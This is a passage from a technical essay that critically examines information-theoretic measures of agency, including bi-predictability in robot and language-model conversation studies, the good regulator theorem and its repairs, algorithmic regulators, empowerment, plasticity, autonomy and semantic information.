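The last row almost matches the robots' results. *The Informational Cost of Agency* answers this sort of objection by arguing that binning bias affects systems with and without agents equally if both are binned the same way. But the team used 16 bins for the pendulum and three for the robots. Small samples also push P towards one half with two variables and one third with three, so the bias favours the hypothesis.

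Grouping by body part limits the bias because it leaves fewer possible symbols. Without grouping, 17 numbers in three bins each would allow about 129 million observations. If a leg's group consists of three joint angles, three joint speeds and three torques, it has only 729 possible observations and 27 possible actions. Many of the 729 may never occur, because a regular gait repeats itself. With 27 actions, H(A) can't exceed 4.75 bits, so windows in which no observation repeated would give a P of about 0.39 instead of 0.33.

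The estimated entropies may still be close to the limit of 8.2 bits. The team chose three bins partly because four gave unreliable entropies. They also tried bins that each held the same number of readings, and found the results flat and uninformative. Using four bins or equally filled bins tends to raise the estimated entropies towards the limit, and P barely changes once they reach it.

The average values of H(S), H(A), H(S′) and the joint entropies within a window would settle this, but the preprints give only P and D for the robots' baseline. If the joint entropy of states and actions is well below 8.2 bits, the bias is probably small. A more direct check is to shuffle the outcomes within each window and recalculate P. Shuffling destroys the real connection, so any P that remains is bias.

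### Conversations between language models

*The Informational Cost of Agency* cites language-model conversations as evidence that low P is not unique to HalfCheetah. In *Token Statistics Reveal Conversational Drift in Multi-turn LLM Interaction*, Hafez and Nazeri (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, talk to three larger "teacher" models. The state S was the whole conversation so far, the action A was the small model's reply, and the outcome S′ was the teacher's next prompt. The study covered 4,574 turns under 34 combinations of test, teacher and settings. P averaged 0.275 over the 3,659 turns of the undisturbed conversations.

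Hafez and Nazeri compared P with the similarity between texts, as measured by a separate language model, and with a score from 1 to 7 that GPT-4o-mini gave each reply for relevance, coherence and helpfulness. P correlated with similarity at a statistically significant level in 29 of the 34 conditions (85 per cent), and with the scores in 15 (44 per cent). Hafez and Nazeri conclude that P follows the structure of a conversation more than its quality. These percentages don't measure how strong the correlations were, since with 100 turns a correlation of 0.2 is enough for significance.

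The main difficulty is that this P isn't the quantity in the definition. A joint entropy depends on how often each combination of state, action and outcome occurs, but each turn has only one context, one reply and one prompt. Hafez and Nazeri instead pooled the tokens (words and parts of words) from the texts, ignoring their order, and calculated the entropy of the pooled tokens. If all three texts used the same tokens in the same proportions, the pooled tokens would have the same entropy as each text, and P would be one third.

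The context soon becomes far longer than the prompt or the reply, reaching 58,000 to 94,000 tokens in conversations of 200 turns. Adding a short prompt to such a large collection of tokens hardly changes its entropy, so the calculation counts almost all of the prompt's entropy as shared. Suppose the context and reply contain 9,960 tokens with an entropy of 8.6 bits, and the next prompt consists of 40 different tokens, none of which appears in the context or reply. The prompt's entropy is 5.32 bits, and the calculation counts 5.30 of those bits as shared with the conversation.

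In a long conversation, the formulas therefore reduce to

P ≈ H(S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

D ≈ H(S′) − H(S)

D is then negative mainly because a short prompt uses a smaller range of tokens than a long conversation. We can estimate how much of the results this explains by assuming entropies of 8.6 bits for the context and 6 bits for the reply, which are plausible for English text of these lengths. We can then calculate the entropy of each teacher's prompts from its reported D, and use that entropy to calculate P.

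| Teacher | Reported D | P calculated from D | Reported P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.62 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −3.18 | 0.271 | 0.275 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.52 | 0.258 | 0.256 |

I chose the two assumed values to suit the data, so the close match is weak evidence by itself.

Differences in the teachers' prompts, such as their length, could account for the reported values without any difference in how well the two sides predict each other.

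The same problem affects the test for disruptions. After 30 normal turns, Hafez and Nazeri inserted contradictions, changes of topic or irrelevant remarks at five fixed points. P, D and backward uncertainty changed significantly in all nine combinations of disruption and teacher, while forward uncertainty changed significantly in only one. The short formulas predict this pattern, because forward uncertainty stays close to zero and the other three signals all depend on the entropy of the next prompt. The inserted messages were all about 40 words long. If the teachers' usual prompts were longer, P would have dropped even for a relevant message of that length. Inserting relevant 40-word messages would be a useful control.

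Text similarity and the GPT-4o-mini scores also detected all nine disruptions, so the test can't show which method is most sensitive. P takes less compute because it only requires counting tokens.

### Detecting faults in the robots

The case for P as a fault detector is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how one third is interpreted, because even a biased estimate of P can change when something breaks.

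The team tested each of the 21 robots under eight disturbances, one per run, for 168 trials in all. From the fifteenth episode onwards, they added noise to the motors (1, 3 or 4 per cent) or to the observations (1 or 3 per cent), pushed the torso with a force of 5 or 10 newtons, or raised gravity by 10 per cent. The monitor raised an alarm if P, D, forward uncertainty or backward uncertainty moved more than three standard deviations from its average over the first 14 episodes. The team applied the same rule to the robot's reward.

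| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay, in windows |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 89.3% | 42 |
| P | 73.2% | 74 |
| Forward uncertainty | 70.8% | 69 |
| Backward uncertainty | 69.6% | 75 |
| D | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window starts every 50 steps, so the delays of 42 and 184 windows correspond to about two and nine episodes. In the main comparison, the monitor detected 89.3 per cent of disturbances and reward detected 44.0 per cent, but the monitor had four chances to raise an alarm and reward had only one. Individually, the information signals still detect 69 to 73 per cent and respond more than twice as fast as reward. The advantage is clearest for the SAC agents. For the PPO agents, the disturbances shifted each information signal by about as much as they shifted reward, relative to normal variation, so the monitor did better only by combining signals.

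*The Informational Cost of Agency* acknowledges that the team did not measure false alarms on separate, undisturbed runs. The rate could be high, because a single crossing at any time in the remaining 36 episodes counts as a detection. Those episodes contain 120 windows that don't overlap. If a signal varied normally and independently from one such window to the next, it would cross the line by chance in about 28 per cent of undisturbed runs. With four independent signals, at least one would cross in 73 per cent of runs. D is the difference between two of the other signals, so the four aren't independent, and the monitor's rate would probably lie between these two figures. Running each robot for 50 undisturbed episodes would give the actual rate.

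*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* is also inconsistent about which robots its results include. It says the team excluded five of the 21 robots from the detection analysis because their rewards were too unstable. But 89.3 and 44.0 per cent correspond to 150 and 74 of the full 168 trials, which include all 21.

Reward is also a fairly weak baseline. Noise in the observations changes their distribution directly, so a monitor that used only the observations might detect it just as soon. Comparing P with existing methods for detecting unusual inputs would show whether measuring the whole loop improves detection.

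### Independent evidence

*The Informational Cost of Agency* describes the pendulum, the conversations and an earlier study of image-recognition networks as three independent validations. Hafez and Nazeri, both of Semarx, co-wrote all three studies. The paper cites the image study for the entropies and mutual information that go into P, but gives no value of P for it. The arXiv papers on bi-predictability all appear to come from the same group, with no replication or published criticism from outside it. But Hafez and Nazeri have released their transcripts, code and values for every turn, so other researchers can check whether P in the conversations does more than follow the entropy of the next prompt.

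## Whether using information means having a model

The bounds on control and the measurements of P both leave open what happens inside a regulator. One can try to get there from the Touchette–Lloyd bound in three steps:

1. A regulator that reduces entropy by more than the blind baseline must have mutual information with the state.
2. Mutual information with the state is a trace of modelling.
3. So a regulator that beats the baseline models its environment.

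The first step is what researchers who study the foundations of agency call a selection theorem, because it infers a property of a system from the fact that the system performs well enough to survive selection. It applies to any policy that beats the baseline, even a mediocre policy, and it gives a number of bits.

The second step is much weaker. In a toilet cistern, the rising water lifts a float, whose arm closes the valve. The valve's position follows the water level closely, so the two have high mutual information, but the mechanism is a single lever that stores nothing about past levels and makes no predictions about future ones. Step 2 is false unless the lever counts as a model of the tank, and if it does count, step 3 adds almost nothing to step 1. Information about the state may be necessary for a world model that guides action, but it isn't sufficient.

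### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to close this gap is the theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. In their set-up, the state and action fully determine the outcome, and a regulator is optimal if no other policy gives a lower H(Y) for the same distribution of states. To simplify the proof, they also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action by a mapping h from states to actions:

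A = h(X)

The proof has two steps.

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall makes the distribution more uneven, which lowers H(Y). But nothing can improve on an optimal regulator, so all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
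2. In each state, the regulator can therefore keep one of these actions and drop the others without affecting the outcome. What remains is a mapping.

"Simplest" here means only that the regulator has no needless randomness. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and call those "unnecessarily complex".

Conant and Ashby call every good regulator a "model" in their title, but they mean only that the mapping h exists. They chose this definition after considering many kinds of model, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and finding no natural boundary between models and other things. They remark that it might seem possible to make any claim true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions.

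Conant and Ashby's definition of a model covers regulators that ignore the state, since h, the mapping from states to actions, can be constant. If a spring always returns the switch to 0, a regulator that does nothing is optimal, and so it counts as a "model" of the switch. The person who stays at home every day instead of deciding about an umbrella is likewise a "model" of the weather. In both cases I(X;A) is zero, so the good regulator theorem doesn't imply any mutual information between state and action. Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment, but the theorem shows only that it need not act at random.

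Conant and Ashby's paper on the good regulator theorem has over 1,700 citations, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims, according to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* judges the main theorem correct but trivial. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) still gives the theorem a stronger reading, crediting Conant and Ashby with the view that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) borrows the idea of defining a model by an isomorphism, but considers the theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

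### Memory and varied tasks

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in two stages in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). Conant and Ashby's proof lets the regulator see the state perfectly. Wentworth instead gives it an observation, which may be incomplete, and has it maximize expected utility. Two observations that give the same probabilities for the state pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It behaves as if it calculated the probabilities from the observation and then chose its action using only those probabilities. But a table that lists an action for each observation would behave identically without calculating any probabilities. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version of the theorem to noisy systems.

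The second stage adds memory. The regulator makes an observation, keeps some of it, and later learns which task it has to perform. It then has only its memory and the task to go on. Wentworth proves that the content of the memory must correspond one-to-one with the posterior, meaning the probabilities of the states given the observation, under four conditions:

- The regulator's decisions maximize expected utility.
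- Information arrives in at least two instalments, and the regulator has to keep the first until it decides.
- The memory holds as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task requires different actions.

The fourth condition means the memory has to distinguish any two observations with different posteriors, or the regulator would get some task wrong. The third means it can't distinguish observations with the same posterior, because that would waste memory.

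Suppose a player sees which of four numbered cups in a row hides a ball, and must later answer a question without looking. If the question is always whether the ball is in the left-hand pair, one bit of memory is enough, though it doesn't identify the cup. If the question could be either that or whether the cup's number is odd, the player needs two bits, which together identify the cup. Neither question depends on the cups' colour, so a minimal memory leaves it out.

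When the observation is uncertain, the tasks have to be more varied. A player who is 60 per cent sure that the ball is on the left and one who is 70 per cent sure will both answer "left". Telling them apart takes a bet that is worth taking only above some probability between the two, such as 65 per cent. For the memory to hold the exact probabilities, the regulator must face bets at all the relevant odds.

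This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, since the memory has to describe the state before any particular use. It also shows why the float valve needs no model, since the valve has a single task and the information is available when it acts, so it has nothing to remember. Even when all four conditions hold, the memory can use any one-to-one code and need not resemble the system it describes.

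### The internal model principle

Control theory has a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) summarizes its conditions. In the classical case, the controlled system is linear and its coefficients don't change over time. A second linear system of finite size, the exosystem, generates the targets and disturbances, and the controller doesn't affect it. The controller has to bring the error to zero in the long run, even if the controlled system changes slightly. The principle is that any controller that does this contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

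Suppose a heater must supply 300 watts to keep a room at 20 degrees, and its controller supplies 100 watts for each degree by which the room falls short. The room can't stay at 20 degrees, because with no shortfall there is no heating. An engineer could add a fixed 300 watts, but that fails as soon as somebody opens a window. A controller can instead keep a running total of the shortfall over time and heat in proportion to that total, which rises until the shortfall disappears and then stays constant. A constant disturbance follows the rule "the next value equals the present one", and the running total follows the same rule when the shortfall is zero. For a disturbance that oscillates at a known frequency, the controller needs an oscillator of that frequency.

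The principle requires the controller to contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbances. It doesn't require a model of the room beyond what the controller needs to keep it stable, and it doesn't cover imperfect regulators. An ordinary on–off thermostat, for example, lets the temperature swing around its target, so it doesn't need a running total. For nonlinear systems, similar results need further conditions, and Ruffini notes that a complete equivalent is not generally available.

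### What the formula does not count

The running total in the heater's controller carries information about the present heat loss, so it contributes to I(X;A). The decision to use a running total rather than an oscillator reflects how the heat loss behaves over time, but it adds nothing to I(X;A), which depends only on the distribution of states and the policy, not on whether the policy suits the dynamics, P(Y|X,A).

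In the small table that illustrated Ashby's law, the formula assigns one bit to each of two policies, but only one of them pairs its moves with the disturbances in a way that fits the table. Whoever designed that policy had to know the table, and the formula doesn't measure that knowledge.

A policy can contain far more knowledge of the environment than the information per step measures. In Polani's grid with shuffled labels, an agent needs a little over one bit per step to choose its moves. There are 24 ways to assign four labels to four directions, so writing down what the labels mean takes 4.6 bits per cell, or about 555 bits for all 121 cells. The information per step includes none of this, because the shuffle happens once and the policy already takes it into account. The formula of Harwood, Faustino and Altair does count such knowledge. Under it, an optimal policy for an environment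 with 1,000 states and four actions carries 2,000 bits about the dynamics, although a single action of that policy carries at most two bits about the state.

An observer can change what counts as part of the state and what counts as fixed. If someone reshuffled the labels before every episode, the labels would be part of the state, and the agent's dependence on them could count towards I(X;A). Knowledge of anything the observer treats as fixed adds nothing to I(X;A).

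A model of how a system works does not require mutual information with the system's present state. A locksmith may understand exactly how a lock works and still not know its combination, in which case her guesses have no mutual information with the combination. Mutual information is required when a model of the present state influences what the regulator does.

### Shortest programs instead of entropy

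Ruffini's algorithmic regulator does count knowledge of the dynamics. It replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. K(x) doesn't require a probability distribution, so it applies to a single record.

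In Ruffini's set-up, the world W and the regulator R are both deterministic programs. They interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a string, the readout, such as a record of errors. Their shared information is

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

or the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together. Ruffini says that the regulator contains a model of the world if this is positive, up to a small error term. The complexity gap is

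Δ = K(readout with the regulator off) − K(readout with the regulator on)

and a good regulator is one with Δ > 0.

Now suppose that an observer sees the simple readout, knows the complexity of the unregulated one, and wonders which programs produced it. Before seeing anything, the observer gives a program of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so that shorter programs are more likely. Ruffini's theorem is that any particular pair then has a probability of at most

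C × 2^M(W:R) × 2^(−Δ)

where C is a constant. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Given a readout x, a pair (W,R) that produces it has a probability of roughly 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
2. By the definition of shared information, K(W,R) = K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R).
3. Running W with the regulator off prints the unregulated readout, so K(W) is at least as large as that readout's complexity, up to a constant. Substituting this gives M(W:R) − Δ − K(R) in the exponent, and dropping K(R) gives the bound.

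A simple readout alone doesn't show that the regulator and the world share information, as Ruffini acknowledges. If the world prints only zeros and the regulator does nothing, the two have a very short joint program, but they have no information to share. Comparing the readout with the unregulated one rules out this case.

The theorem does not rule out a regulator that works like a mute button. Suppose the world is a loudspeaker that plays a stored random string of 1,000 bits, but any signal from the regulator silences it. The regulator's program is "send a signal". The readout has a complexity of about 1,000 bits with the regulator off and almost none with it on, so Δ is about 1,000, yet the regulator and the world share almost no information. This is consistent with the theorem because each such world has a probability of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such worlds, one for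 each string, so their combined probability doesn't shrink towards zero as Δ grows.

Ruffini then claims that the probability of M(W:R) falling short of Δ by k bits or more is at most of order 2⁻ᵏ. The mute button is a counterexample, because M(W:R) falls almost 1,000 bits short in that case. The bound applies to one pair at a time and doesn't automatically extend to a large set of pairs.

Restoring the term that the last step dropped shows what went wrong. K(R) − M(W:R) equals K(R|W), the number of bits needed to describe the regulator given the world's program. The sharper bound, which Ruffini also gives, is therefore C × 2^(−Δ) × 2^(−K(R|W)). K(R|W) can be low because the regulator copies parts of the world or just because it is simple. A regulator that stores the whole 1,000-bit string and cancels it shares 1,000 bits with the world, but this doesn't make it more probable than the one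 that presses the button.

The argument does work if the observer knows that K(R) is large, because a complicated regulator that makes the readout simple probably shares much of its content with the world. For simple regulators, the problem is the baseline. Ruffini compares the regulator with no regulator, while Touchette and Lloyd compare it with the best blind policy, which would also press the mute button.

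Nobody can compute K, so Ruffini suggests using the output length of a compression program. That length is only an upper limit on the K of each readout, so the difference between two lengths can be too large or too small.

A direct algorithmic copy of the Touchette–Lloyd bound also fails. For single strings X, A and Y, it would be

K(X) − K(Y) ≤ B + M(X:A)

where B is the largest reduction for any state and action that share almost no information. A commenter on a web forum sketched a counterexample, which is easy to make concrete. Take a random string of 1,000 bits as a special state and its first 50 bits as a special action. If the two occur together, the output is all zeros. Otherwise, the output is the state, unchanged. Pairs that share fewer than 40 bits, say, never include the special one, so B is zero. The special pair shares 50 bits, but reduces the complexity by almost 1,000.

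Touchette and Lloyd's proof avoids this problem because it counts a fixed action as blind whatever the state is. Whether two individual strings share information, by contrast, doesn't depend on how they were chosen. The counterexample also relies on a formula that doesn't treat the rule for producing the output as already known. That rule contains the special string, so once the rule is known, the string takes only a few bits to describe and the violation disappears. This alone doesn't prove that the bound holds in general when the rule is known.

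### Models that an observer attributes

Some regulators seem to have no model. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors, so that they might steer towards a lamp without storing anything. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, proved a theorem that covers these cases too. They consider a deterministic agent and environment, and a set of joint states that an observer considers good. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the system never leaves it once inside.

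An observer can then attribute beliefs to the agent. In each internal state, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with that internal state in the closed set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, provided the agent is also allowed to forget things. Every good regulator therefore has a model in this sense, and the regulator need not be simple or optimal.

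For example, suppose a thermostat controls a heater that warms a room by one degree per step when it is on, and the room cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. Once the temperature is cycling between these limits, the heater is on at 19 or 20 degrees and off at 20 or 21. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. Averaged over a full cycle, the thermostat's action at each step carries half a bit of information about the temperature at the start of that step.

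The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief, that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's model, which changes with every clue. They leave open how to separate the trivial parts of a model from the rest. Mutual information identifies the doorstop's model as trivial, because a single state can't carry any information. It is less help with the thermostat, because we can't tell from its half bit of mutual information whether attributing beliefs to it adds anything to a description of its switch.

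These beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and another observer could attribute different ones. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, object that theorems of this sort start from a successful regulator and don't explain how it came about. They want to distinguish the observer's model from what the system's own organization does, but they offer a framework rather than a theorem.

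One of Horibe and Suzuki's examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a loss of oxygen. If warmth stops predicting this loss, the bacteria can evolve to weaken the response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the association is part of the bacterium's organization and not just an observer's description. If X is the temperature, I(X;A) doesn't capture the association, because a mutant that suppressed the same genes when the temperature fell would carry just as much information about the temperature but would prepare for the loss of oxygen at the wrong time.

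## Whether information bounds can tell agents from other systems

Carrying information about the environment could be a mark of agency, even though it doesn't amount to having a model of the environment. Someone who uses the bounds to identify agents may be claiming that every agent satisfies them, that only agents do, or that agents satisfy them in a distinctive way. The bounds are theorems about probability distributions, so they hold for rocks and rivers too. Taken literally, the first claim is therefore true but doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, and the second is false.

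Both claims would be better stated as a test of whether a system's actions carry information about the state, since a system can fail that test. Seven simple systems show whether the systems that pass are the ones with agency.

| System | I(X;A), in bits | Lower bound from entropy, in bits | An agent in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earplugs | 0 | 0 | No |
| Noise-cancelling headphones | at least 3.32 per sample | 3.32 per sample | No |
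| Thermostat | 0.5 per step | 0 | No |
| Passive walking machine | 0 | 0 | No |
| Clock that agrees with another clock | 3.58 | 0 | No |
| Pianist playing a memorised piece | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Person who rolls dice to choose each action | 0 | 0 | Doubtful |

Three systems that aren't agents have positive information, and the clearest agent has none.

### The seven systems

The bound can separate a device with a sensor from one without, even when neither is an agent. Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones, for example, can make a room sound equally quiet. Suppose each reduces the sound's amplitude tenfold, and the sound wave follows a normal distribution. The entropy then falls by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, for each independent sample of the wave. Earplugs need no information because they muffle every sound in the same way. The headphones pick up the sound with a microphone and play an inverted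 copy. Playing a fixed sound would shift the distribution without lowering its entropy, so the headphones' blind baseline is zero and their output must carry at least 3.32 bits about each sample.

The thermostat's half bit comes from the heating cycle in the previous section. The lower bound is zero because each step of the cycle leaves the temperature as uncertain as it was before.

In 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a controller. Gravity supplies the energy and the legs swing like pendulums. If the deviation caused by a stumble halves with every step, the uncertainty about it falls by one bit per step without the machine needing any information. A person whose legs worked this way might also be watching the ground, but the bound would not reveal this because the baseline is already high. The zero in the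 table also assumes that nothing the machine does counts as an action. If an observer treats the left leg as the controller and the rest of the machine as its environment, the two share a lot of mutual information, as do the parts of any coordinated mechanism.

Suppose a kitchen clock and a town hall clock follow the same radio signal. If all twelve hours are equally likely, each clock carries 3.58 bits about the other, although neither affects the other. A common cause can even let a heating timer regulate a house's temperature. If nights are always cold and days always warm, and the timer runs the heating only at night, its setting carries one bit about the outside temperature, because both follow the Earth's rotation. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem covers the timer, since the theorem requires only a statistical dependence between action and state. An observer would have to intervene, for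 example by cooling the house at noon, to discover that the timer doesn't respond to the temperature.

The pianist's piano always starts in the same condition and always works, so H(X) is zero. Mutual information can't exceed H(X), so it is zero too. All her skill is in her policy, which the formula doesn't measure. A player piano, which reads the piece from a roll of punched paper, also has zero mutual information. So does the person with the dice, because her actions are independent of the state, even though they have high entropy and would meet the preprints' choice condition for agency.

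This leaves the claim that agents use information in a distinctive way. Researchers have proposed several measures that could support it.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005, looked for a general alternative to utility functions, which someone has to design separately for each task. They proposed the information capacity of the agent's actuators. For a starting state x and n actions, this is

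empowerment = max I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; Y | X = x)

where Y is what the agent's sensors register after the last action and the maximum covers all probability distributions over action sequences. It is the same as the steering capacity defined earlier, calculated for one known starting state.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026, working draft) shows that in a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. In Polani's 11 × 11 grid, for example, two moves from the centre can lead to nine cells, so empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. From a corner, where walls block two of the four moves, two moves can lead to only six cells, so empowerment is 2.58 bits. Shuffling the move labels changes neither figure, although it greatly raised the information an agent needed to find the goal.

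Empowerment does not depend on the agent's actual policy. A later introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), notes that the action distribution that achieves the maximum differs from the one the agent follows. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximising policy only to score a state, not to predict what a person in that state will do. In the earlier example of a million-bit channel behind a 50-bit password, a person who doesn't know the password still has an empowerment of about a million bits, because one of the available action sequences starts with the right password.

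Empowerment therefore measures the situation an agent is in. The pianist and the person with the dice have the same empowerment if they sit at the same piano. High empowerment also doesn't imply knowledge. Csaky constructs environments in which an agent has arbitrarily high empowerment but learns nothing about the hidden state, and others in which an agent identifies the hidden state completely but can't influence anything.

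The original definition also assumes that the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance. Capdepuy extended it in 2011 to agents that observe as they go, by replacing mutual information with directed information, according to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026). Suppose a coin toss sets a switch, and the agent then flips the switch or leaves it alone. The final position alone gives no information about the agent's action, so the original measure is zero. Directed information is one bit because it also accounts for the position before the action.

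### Plasticity

Empowerment measures influence in one direction, from the agent to what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, defined a counterpart for the other direction. An agent's plasticity is the directed information from its observations to its actions:

plasticity = max I(O → A)

The maximum covers a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one, plasticity is the directed information in that environment. Abel and colleagues generalised directed information to compare any stretch of observations with any stretch of actions. Plasticity is zero for an agent that always does the same thing or acts at random, so it distinguishes the person who chooses actions by rolling dice from someone who responds to what happens.

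Plasticity is the "mirror" of empowerment because an agent and its environment have the same mathematical form. Each receives symbols and emits symbols in reply. If the two swap roles, the agent's observations become the environment's actions, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues give the example of two poker players, Alice and Bob. More chips give Alice more possible bets and therefore more empowerment, and they also raise the plasticity Bob can have when playing against her.

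For one agent in one environment, the two quantities limit each other. Their sum equals the mutual information between the record of actions and the record of observations, by the conservation law for directed information, and this can't exceed the capacity of either record. (The published formula counts b − a steps in a window from step a to step b, but there are b − a + 1.) Csaky derives a similar limit for an agent connected to its environment only through an interface of limited capacity.

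Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off by imagining a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever controls the light completely in the room at one end and has no effect in the room at the other. In a simplified version of the middle room, the light follows the lever half the time and a coin toss the other half, so it matches the lever three-quarters of the time.

| Mouse in the middle room | Information from lever to light, bits per step | Information from light to lever, bits per step |
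|---|---|---|
| Sets the lever at random | 0.19 | 0 |
| Sets the lever to match the last light | 0 | 0.81 |

Neither total exceeds one bit, the capacity of a light that is either on or off.

The second mouse has no measured influence on the light, even though its lever affects the light as much as the other mouse's does, because anyone who has seen the earlier lights already knows where the lever will be. Every deterministic agent has no measured influence for the same reason.

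Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. If empowerment refers to the system's actual policy, this definition excludes every deterministic feedback controller, just as the preprints' choice condition does. If it refers to everything the system could do with its actuators, a thermostat in a draughty room qualifies as an agent, because its heater could influence the temperature and the temperature influences its heater.

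The pianist fails on either reading, because every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. Abel and colleagues admit that this may seem puzzling, and suggest measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or beliefs instead, since even a deterministic world can look random to an agent that remembers only its last five observations.

### Informational autonomy

Another approach asks how far a system determines its own future. In 2008, Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed to measure autonomy by the information that a system's present state gives about its next state, for someone who already knows the history of the environment:

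autonomy = I(Zₜ ; Zₜ₊₁ | X₁,…,Xₜ)

where Z is the state of the system and X that of the environment. A system that merely reacts to its environment scores zero, because the history already predicts what it will do. A system that changes at random also scores zero, because its present state says nothing about its next one.

An ordinary wall clock scores high on this measure. If somebody set it to a random hour and nothing has disturbed it since, the present hour determines the next one and the environment's history provides no information about either, so its autonomy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The kitchen clock scores zero because the history of the radio signal determines the position of its hands. Neither clock is an agent, so autonomy in this sense isn't enough for agency.

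The thermostat's measured autonomy depends on the length of the history. In its cycle between 19 and 21 degrees, a reading of 20 does not show whether the heater is on, and the heater's current state then determines its next one. This happens at every second step, so autonomy given only the latest reading is half a bit. With the last two readings, an observer can tell whether the room is warming or cooling and so predict the heater's next state, and the autonomy falls to zero. But the room is warming only because the thermostat turned the heater on. When a system influences its environment, the environment's history also reflects the system's own past decisions, and the formula counts these as the environment's influence.

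The measure also requires someone to decide in advance which variables belong to the system. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia object in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* that such measures can't reveal where an autonomous system ends and its environment begins.

### Semantic information

None of these measures considers what the information does for the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count only the information that a system needs in order to survive. Their procedure has four steps:

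1. Choose a system, an environment, a timescale, and a viability function that measures how well the system persists. They use the negative of the system's entropy, since a living thing has to stay within a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its atoms.
2. Let the system and the environment interact, and record the viability at the end.
3. Scramble some of the information that the system has about the environment, leave everything else as it was, and repeat the run.
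4. Find the scrambling that removes the most information without changing the viability. Whatever information it leaves is semantic information.

Suppose an animal has one bit of information about which of two places contains food, and 1,000 other bits about its surroundings. Scrambling the first bit would send the animal to the wrong place half the time, but scrambling the other 1,000 would not affect its survival. The animal therefore has 1,001 bits of mutual information with its surroundings, of which one bit is semantic information.

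Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the idea to rocks, hurricanes and birds. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many crumble to dust within a year. A hurricane needs a steady supply of energy to persist, but it is just as likely to last the next hour over a different stretch of warm ocean. Birds that have hidden food for the winter, however, may starve if someone moves them to another forest, because the food is no longer where they remember hiding it. The birds therefore have a lot of semantic information, while the rocks and hurricanes have almost none. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

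The two clocks score zero because the procedure intervenes to break the match between them, and each keeps running anyway. The thermostat and the headphones also score zero, because they last as long with scrambled readings as with correct ones. But these scores depend on what we count as part of the system. If the system is a house whose pipes would freeze without heating, the thermostat's information helps the house survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the reverse case of an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the person is the system, the device belongs to the environment, and the environment's information about the system keeps the system alive.

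Survival is also a narrow measure of information's value. A honeybee that detects an intruder and stings it usually dies, so the information reduces the bee's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat information that lowers viability as a kind of error. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, but the bee has made no such mistake. Taking the colony as the system solves the problem for bees, but not for a person who risks their life for a stranger.

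Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. Negative entropy doesn't capture whether a system remains the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They argue that viability is still less arbitrary than a utility function, because it applies to any physical system and because an agent nearly always has to exist to achieve its other goals. They also suggest searching for the boundaries and timescales that maximize semantic information, which might identify agents automatically, but they leave this to later work.

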